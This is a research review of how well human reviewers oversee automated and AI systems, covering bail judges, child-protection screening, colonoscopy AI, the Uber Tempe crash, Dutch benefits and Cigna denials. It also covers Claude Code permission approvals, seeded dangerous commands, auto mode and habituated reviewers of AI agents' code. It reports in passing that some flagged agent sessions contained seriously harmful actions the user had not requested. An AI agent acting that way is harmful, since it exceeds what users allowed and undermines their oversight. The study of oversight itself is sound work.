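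In an online experiment, 51 data scientists built models to decide on loans. Some got notifications throughout, some only at the end and some never. The notifications led participants to deal with missing data, keep protected characteristics out of their models, and reduce differences in performance between demographic groups. They also made participants more sceptical of their own models. If the split was even, each group had only about 17 people, so the experiment is better evidence that such notifications can change a model than of how large the change usually is.

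Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, tested a simpler nudge on non-experts. Participants had ten minutes to build the best-performing model they could from 10,000 American mortgage records, by ticking the variables it should use and choosing an algorithm. Of 48 recruits, 14 failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions, which left 17 in each of two groups. If someone in the nudge group ticked race, gender or ethnicity, the interface displayed a caution below the list that the selected fields could introduce bias. After training, this group also saw a chart of how the model treated each demographic group.

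The nudge group's final models used an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive variables, compared with 2.35 in the other group. The researchers also measured the share of approved applicants whom each model would approve too. The largest gap in this share between applicant groups averaged 4.7 percentage points with the nudge and 14.2 without it. Both sets of participants found the tool about equally easy to use. Those who saw the warning and chart rated their own models slightly less acceptable for real loan decisions, although the models were fairer on the approval measure, but the difference in ratings could have been due to chance.

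These effects are large for a sentence and a bar chart, perhaps partly because participants could apply the remedy with one click. By contrast, the reminder that Cowgill and colleagues gave to engineers identified no particular variable and did little to reduce bias. But Li and Toxtli-Hernández did not compare the accuracy of the two groups' models, so it is unknown whether the fairer ones were less accurate. Their measure of fairness also treats lenders' past decisions as correct. If the lenders had wrongly refused many self-employed people, a model could repeat all those refusals and still show no gap. The warning also would not have appeared for variables missing from its list, such as type of employment.

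### A story or a toolkit

*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the behavioural framework described earlier, which holds that people need capability, opportunity and motivation to act responsibly. The participants were 12 data scientists, each with at least five years' experience. Each first built a model without help, to predict either loan risk or income, then did the other task at least a day later. For the second task, six of them read a short story about unfairness at the top of their worksheet. The loan version described banks' history of bias and a finding that 56% of female applicants would have received a worse offer than comparable men. The other six had Aequitas, a free toolkit that audits a model for bias and displays the results.

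The researchers watched recordings of each session and counted how many of 12 responsible steps, such as examining subgroups in the data or auditing the predictions, each person took. They also calculated the ratio between disadvantaged and other groups' false discovery rates, the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

| Average per person | Story group, first task | Story group, with story | Toolkit group, first task | Toolkit group, with toolkit |
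|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible steps (of 12) | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Model accuracy | 60% or slightly less | 60% | 61% | 58% |

Both groups took more responsible steps, but only the toolkit group's models became significantly fairer. This fits the idea that motivation achieves little without the means to act on it. The story also seems to have made participants more diligent in general. None of the six who read it had compared different kinds of model in the first task, but four did so afterwards. This is good practice but isn't necessarily related to fairness.

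However, everyone worked without help first, so part of the improvement may have come from practice, or from guessing after the first session what the researchers were looking for. A third group that did both tasks without help would have shown how large that part was. The toolkit's advantage on the checklist is also partly automatic, since auditing for bias is one of the 12 steps and Aequitas is designed to do that. Chance may also have contributed, because the toolkit group started with less fair models and had more room to improve.

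Three of the six people in the story group were women, and the toolkit group had none. Some of the women said they had paid more attention because they could relate to the female applicants in the story. A story may therefore work less well on a team of men, or when the people at risk are unlike anyone on the team, such as carpenters with irregular incomes when the team is made up of data scientists.

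Participants reported that the toolkit took significantly more mental effort. Accuracy also fell slightly, but six people are too few to tell whether this was chance or a real loss. Dong and colleagues used one definition of fairness, equal false discovery rates, which is equivalent to equal precision. As Chouldechova's arithmetic shows, a model can meet that definition while wrongly flagging far more good borrowers in one group than in another.

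### When nudges help, and for how long

The more successful nudges in these trials pointed to a particular case or variable that the person could act on immediately. That these features explain their success is only a hypothesis, because no experiment varied a nudge's specificity alone. A specific nudge, like a more specific label for the clerk, also requires a reliable way to detect the problem first, which will probably take more work than designing the message.

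*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether they know about the nudge or whether they decide quickly or carefully. Participants in the developer experiments had no launch date to meet and no manager who preferred not to hear about bias. They therefore had little reason to resist the nudges, and on Chater and Loewenstein's "good faith" view, nudges should work best on such people.

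None of the trials shows whether the effects last. The physicians with the traffic light worked for about 75 minutes, the mortgage modellers for ten, and the participants with the meal photos for about fifteen. The bank's clerk would see her label more often in a week than any participant saw theirs. Several users of Aequitas said they would use it again, but nobody checked whether they did. The effect of a default such as the project template may last longer, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading it. However, developers may stop looking at the error rates the template reports.

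The trials also did not measure harm. They recorded judgments about photos, written cases and heart recordings, or the properties of models that nobody later used. As in most experiments on reviewers, the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's would be, from a quarter of the suggestions about meals to half of the medical recommendations.

A bank could fill some of these gaps with seeded errors. Suppose it gives the traffic light to 20 clerks chosen at random, leaves another 20 without it, and places one seeded error a day in each clerk's queue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, the bank would need about 385 seeded errors in each group, which would take four weeks. To detect a rise of 1.4 percentage points, the average in the government trials, it would need about 19,000 in each group, which would take nearly four years. Both sample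 sizes are somewhat too low because clerks differ in skill. The bank would also have to audit a sample of overrides to see whether the light was making clerks reverse good recommendations. Running the test for six months would show whether clerks had begun to ignore the light.

Even a nudge that passed this test might not be the best use of the bank's money. Cowgill and colleagues compared a reminder with better training data, but none of these trials compared a nudge with a change to the system or the job, such as fewer files per clerk. That comparison is the most important one for the dispute between the i-frame and the s-frame.

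## What reviewers do at work: records from deployed systems

Administrative records cover thousands of decisions with real consequences, made by people doing their ordinary jobs. But researchers didn't plant the errors in these records, so they need another way to tell which outputs were wrong. The most useful studies have relied on circumstances the researchers didn't arrange, such as a software fault that changed some scores or a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random.

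### A fault in a child-protection score

The best evidence that reviewers at work can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the exception that Green cites. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records on the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

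The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the software, often zeros in place of the recorded values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports that staff were free to investigate or not, and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Among reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated families they investigated were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

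Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled that way only because of the fault, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and at most 34% of the right ones. Below the highest scores, they hardly distinguished overestimated cases from correctly scored ones.

A "right" label means only that the software worked as designed, so these percentages only approximate a catch rate and a false override rate. The score estimates long-term risk from past records, while the caller may have described something trivial. The county expected staff to weigh both the score and the caller's report.

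Staff could also have produced this pattern without noticing any errors, by ignoring the score and relying on the call and the records. But they didn't ignore it completely. After the launch, the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. They heard the call, which the software did not, and could look up the family's records in a database that the fault hadn't affected. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and it is unclear whether later recruits would do as well. The study is limited because most of the miscalculated scores were close to the correct ones, and nobody knows what happened to many of the children whose cases staff dropped.

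### Outcomes that nobody sees

That last gap affects most records of human review. Researchers call it the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A court can't see whether a detained defendant would have skipped the trial, and a bank can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge detains him. To evaluate this override, a researcher has to know what the defendant would have done if released. The researcher could estimate this from the behaviour of released defendants with the same risk score, but the judge may have detained this man because of something the score left out, such as a threat he made in court. The estimate therefore assumes that the judge noticed nothing useful, when the researcher is trying to find out whether that is true.

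Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or all badly.

They narrowed this range by using the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, take all defendants whose scores fall below a certain cutoff. One judge releases 70% of them, and 14% of those released miss court or are arrested again. A second judge releases 80% and sees 16% misbehave, and a third releases 90% and sees 18%. Extending the line suggests that 20% would misbehave if a judge released everyone below the cutoff, which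 is what the algorithm would do. Repeating this for other cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. The measure of a judge's skill is then

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

A positive difference means the judge's overrides made predictions worse. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a strict judge would otherwise look skilled just for releasing fewer people.

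On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the worse ones did, for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. The two groups also had similar experience, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which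 somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

The method depends on extrapolating beyond what most judges did, although Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other ways of extrapolating. It also treats arrests and missed court dates as the harm to avoid. That is reasonable for this city, where the law allows bail judges to consider only those risks, but an arrest is not proof of a crime.

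The bail judges and the hotline staff both had information that their software didn't, but most of the judges used it badly. The studies don't explain why. Part of the reason may be that Allegheny's software was malfunctioning, so the hotline staff could find the correct information. The bail algorithm was working properly, so a judge could improve on it only by forecasting better than it did.

### When the reviewer has other aims

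An override that looks like a bad prediction may be a deliberate choice. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. A score below a cutoff came with a recommendation for an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared otherwise similar defendants just below and just above the cutoff. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

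The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. They found that judges had shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones without reducing the total, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version of the study, released in 2024, also reported no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

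Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Under the new system, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. A researcher who evaluated sentences only by how accurately they predicted reoffending would count many of these lenient ones as errors. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would disagree, and more data on reoffending wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

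Some departures had less respectable motives. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores influenced judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores.

Judges also consider their own position. Many told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A recommendation can protect the judge. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that they make leniency less risky for the judge.

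Pressure can also make reviewers more deferential. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the added deference brought little benefit to the public.

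### Doctors when the AI is switched off

Bainbridge warned that people who supervise a machine lose the skills they need to correct it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In 20 randomised trials, it raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

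*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI software once they were used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the three months or so before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with it switched off, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

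This is a worrying result, but the design is weak. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between that autumn and winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

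It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They always knew whether the software was on, so they may have searched less carefully without it. That would be just as bad for a patient whose adenoma they missed, but it would need a different remedy. Practice without AI might restore a lost skill, but if the problem was inattention, it might return as soon as the practice ended.

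Doctors generally find more adenomas when the software is on, so the study does not show that it harmed patients overall. The danger is greatest when the software fails, or when a hospital counts on doctors to spot what it misses. In either case, the catch rate the hospital measured at launch might be higher than the actual rate a year later.

### Approving almost everything

When nobody knows which outputs were wrong, people often judge reviewers by how seldom they object. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The clerks may well have been rubber-stamping the results, as critics of automated decisions believe, but the rate would also be this low if the software was right more than 99% of the time and the clerks corrected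 every mistake.

Similar figures exist for AI agents, on a much larger scale. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer, originally asked for permission before acting by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company thinks many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

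Some invented figures show how little the approval rate reveals. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, and consider two users who each reject 30:

| User | Dangerous requests rejected (of 10) | Safe requests rejected (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request carefully | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0 or 1 | 29 or 30 | 97% |

The rejection rate is ec + (1 − e)f, where e is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the catch rate and f is the false override rate, so the rejection rate alone can't determine any of the three. If fewer than 3% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve a larger share of them all than Claude Code's users do.

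In other data from Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they aren't passive about everything. They are more likely to have an opinion about a plan than about a request to run one command among hundreds. This comparison is only suggestive, because a reasonable person would also be more likely to want changes to a plan.

To measure the catch rate directly, the company also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands and let through only six that a tester had rejected.

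These results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was explaining a change to its own product. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked safe commands in this experiment, which the break-even rule also requires. But a false block usually only delays a programmer, so the catch rate matters more here than in lending.

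Anthropic's evidence from actual use is harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and people who choose different modes may give the agent different kinds of task. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

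### What changes with experience

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

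Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users act as humans in the loop and many later become humans on the loop. If so, oversight has declined less than the drop in approvals suggests. But the company points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards manual approval.

An interruption isn't necessarily a safety check either. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were clearly paying attention to whether the work was getting done, but that doesn't show whether they would have noticed a dangerous command. Software is also an easy case because people can run it to see if it works, which a bank can't do with a loan refusal.

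Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their 11,429 reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each reviewer's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

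Yu and colleagues think that habituation, in which people check less because past checks found little, explains this better than a justified rise in trust. They have some good evidence. Submissions stayed about the same size, and in the same projects the approval rate rose for agents' code but fell for code written by people. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved.

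The drop in comments is weaker evidence of careless reviewing than it seems. Reviewers write less about code they are happy to accept, so more approvals would mean fewer comments even if everyone read just as carefully. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the code improved, approving more of it was right. Seeding the code with known errors would distinguish better code from habituation, because habituated reviewers would catch fewer of the errors.

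### Three months of checking an AI tutor

Logs can't record whether reviewers see any point in their work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. The project was action research, meaning the researchers tried to improve the situation as they studied it. They attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops, and changed the tutors' software in the ninth week.

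The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but they found the task repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also disagreed about what counted as good behaviour by the assistant. One tutor noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Above all, they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

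Some of the new features helped. The tutors liked being able to filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other. The filter made the work less dull by letting them choose the conversations they found most stimulating, but it could also weaken oversight, because an assistant may make its mistakes in the boring conversations that reviewers skip. A hospital or bank that offered such a filter would probably want to assign some cases at random too.

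Eight tutors on one course can't represent reviewers in general, and the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. But it adds something to the account by Sterz and colleagues, who treat causal power and motivation as separate conditions. For these tutors, a lack of causal power undermined motivation. A better screen didn't remove their doubts about whether their comments mattered. Those doubts were reasonable, because the project used the comments to change the assistant only once in three months, as the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students.

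## Official and press investigations of harm despite a human reviewer

After a death or a scandal, official investigators can question witnesses under oath, and journalists may obtain internal documents. Investigations of a test car, a benefits office and a health insurer all describe human review that failed to prevent harm.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driving itself with Uber's experimental system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was a human on the loop, there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

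| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identified an imminent collision, then held back from braking for one second without an alert | Looked up about a second before impact |
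| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the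 other three.

The operator had a clear view of a lit road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The system alerted her only a fifth of a second before the collision. An earlier alert might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

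Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put a second employee in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave that job to the driver as well, which let it run more cars. If two people each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would be looking away only about a ninth of the time. The real benefit of a second person might have been smaller, since that person also had a screen to look at, or larger, since few people would watch television beside a colleague. Cameras filmed the operators, and supervisors rarely checked the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so the company knew that some operators did this.

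The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when a machine rarely fails. Complacency can't be the whole explanation, because the show was already streaming before the car reached a public road. But the operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and may have learned that she hardly ever had to intervene.

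The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so prosecutors decided whether to bring charges. They found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide (ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation (Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023)).

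Uber resumed testing after nine months, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's braking system on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to allow for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without an operator's help. Better supervision of the operator might also have saved her, but the software changes made safety depend less on one person's attention.

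### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax office handled childcare benefits, which about 583,000 households were receiving at the time. The tax office used a risk model to select applications for staff to check more closely, and until July 2018 the model's indicators included the applicant's nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who reviewed high-scoring applications were given no reason for the score. Without a reason, they couldn't tell whether an application had been flagged because of the applicant's nationality or something else, such as a missing invoice.

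A mistaken score was only part of the problem. According to the Associated Press, the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could start a fraud investigation. The tax office then demanded thousands of euros back from parents, many of whom could not pay. For years, its rules could require parents to repay the whole benefit if they failed to account for a small part of their childcare costs. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove that she had paid €200 of her own share would have to repay the full €10,000.

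A careful reviewer might not have protected this mother, because her paperwork did contain an error. By the tax office's standard, the model was right to flag her and the reviewer was right to demand the money. A catch rate measured against that standard could be high even while families lost their homes. Preventing this harm required changing the rule, which a staff member checking one file had no power to do.

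That person also could not easily have noticed discrimination, which shows up only across many files. Managers, ministers and judges were better placed to see the pattern, and they had years rather than seconds to do so. The committee's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges shared the blame, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned in January 2021.

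A second parliamentary inquiry asked how the scandal could have happened. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), concluded that the tax authority had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times. The courts' failure matters for any organisation that relies on appeals to correct its reviewers, because even an independent judge will reach the same result as the tax office if they apply the same harsh rule.

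The data protection authority found that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully and fined it €2.75 million, according to the Dutch trade publication Nextens. The authority's chairman complained that the tax office had misled investigators several times (Nextens, *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). The tax office stopped using nationality in the model and blocked staff from looking up applicants' second nationality. In 2025 the government concluded that the tax office's use of another system, the Risk Analysis Model, had also broken the privacy and security rules then in force (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’*, 2025).

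### Cigna's bulk denials

In many American states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, reviewed some claims. A system called PXDX compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the two didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

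PXDX is much simpler than a modern AI model, and Cigna (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". But the doctors, like many reviewers of AI output, had to approve or reject a machine's recommendation.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over those two months. Each month the doctors received a scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

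Before PXDX, genuine review protected patients partly because it was expensive. Processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often saved money by paying a small claim instead of having someone examine it. PXDX removed that protection by letting reviewers sign denials quickly. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without checking the patient's file. It added the test to the PXDX list after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial.

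One patient, the physician Nick van Terheyden, did get a denial reversed. A $350 blood test had confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, though he was unlikely to have one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test was justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A single case isn't enough to tell whether it mattered more that this doctor had the record or that the doctor didn't work for the insurer.

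Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PXDX was meant to speed up payment of routine claims. It also pointed out that its reviews came after treatment, so they could leave patients with a bill but did not deny them care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients in California, it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. Even on this account, the doctors were mostly checking what the computer had already checked. That could catch a software fault, but it would seldom reveal that a patient had an unusual need for the test.

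Dr Alan Muney, who developed the system, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. That may be true of many of them. A House of Representatives committee later noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80% of those appeals (ProPublica). But people probably appeal the refusals that look most mistaken, and Cigna expected only 5% of PXDX denials to be appealed. At that rate, patients would appeal 50 of every 1,000 denials, and if 80% of those appeals also succeeded, they would win 40. The other 950 denials might all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 4% to 99%.

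The courts haven't settled the matter either. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits under their health plans, but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests and had competed unfairly. He did so partly because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)). By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set the trial for November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

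State legislators have moved faster. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary by the industry association RISE Health. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that such laws share the principle that insurers can't deny care based solely on AI.

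Arizona's wording seems to rule out signing 50 denials at once. But it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the doctor to open the patient's file, so a hurried doctor could still sign denials one by one after a glance. Green makes the same objection to requirements for "meaningful" review. Some other laws also check results. Colorado will require periodic accuracy audits of AI-based reviews from January 2027, and Washington requires insurers to report each year on denials that involved AI.

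### Which conditions were missing

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective reviewer help to explain why these cases needed different remedies:

| Condition | Uber's operator | Dutch benefits staff | Cigna's doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Present: working brakes and steering | Limited by the repayment rule | Present: a denial needed their signature |
| Epistemic access | Possible by watching the road, but the car gave no useful warning | Missing: no reasons for the score | Missing, or limited to codes and policies on Cigna's account |
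| Self-control | Weakened by a monotonous job | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fitting intentions | Doubtful: she chose to watch a show | In conflict with pressure to find fraud | In conflict with pressure to work fast |

The operator is the hardest to classify. If the monotony of the job had worn down her self-control, Uber designed a job that people were bound to do badly, and she is a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. If she could have watched the road but preferred the show, she was partly to blame. Supervisors rarely checked on operators but still caught 18 of them, which suggests that the job was a large part of the problem, though it doesn't show that nobody could have done it properly.

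The other two cases don't fit Elish's pattern. The Dutch parliament blamed institutions rather than the staff who handled the files, and the patients are suing Cigna, although doctors' names appeared on the denial letters. Perhaps it is easier to blame one person for a crash that lasted seconds than for a practice that involved hundreds of people over several years.

Investigators can also easily find a missing condition once a review has failed. Many reviewers who are bored, rushed or poorly informed may never approve a terrible decision, because their systems make few dangerous mistakes. To test whether missing conditions predict harm, researchers would have to assess reviewers before knowing how their cases turned out.

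### Why case reports can't show how often review fails

Investigators seldom examine cases in which a human reviewer prevented harm. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB that they had met jaywalkers on their drives. Some operators presumably braked for them, but nobody investigated those interventions. Uber's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents includes a case in which an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle, but only because the test car then hit a parked one.

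Even if investigators found every harmful output that an organisation's reviewers missed, they could not work out what share the reviewers caught without also knowing how many the system produced. If 100 got past the reviewers, the reviewers may have caught half of 200 harmful outputs or 99% of 10,000.

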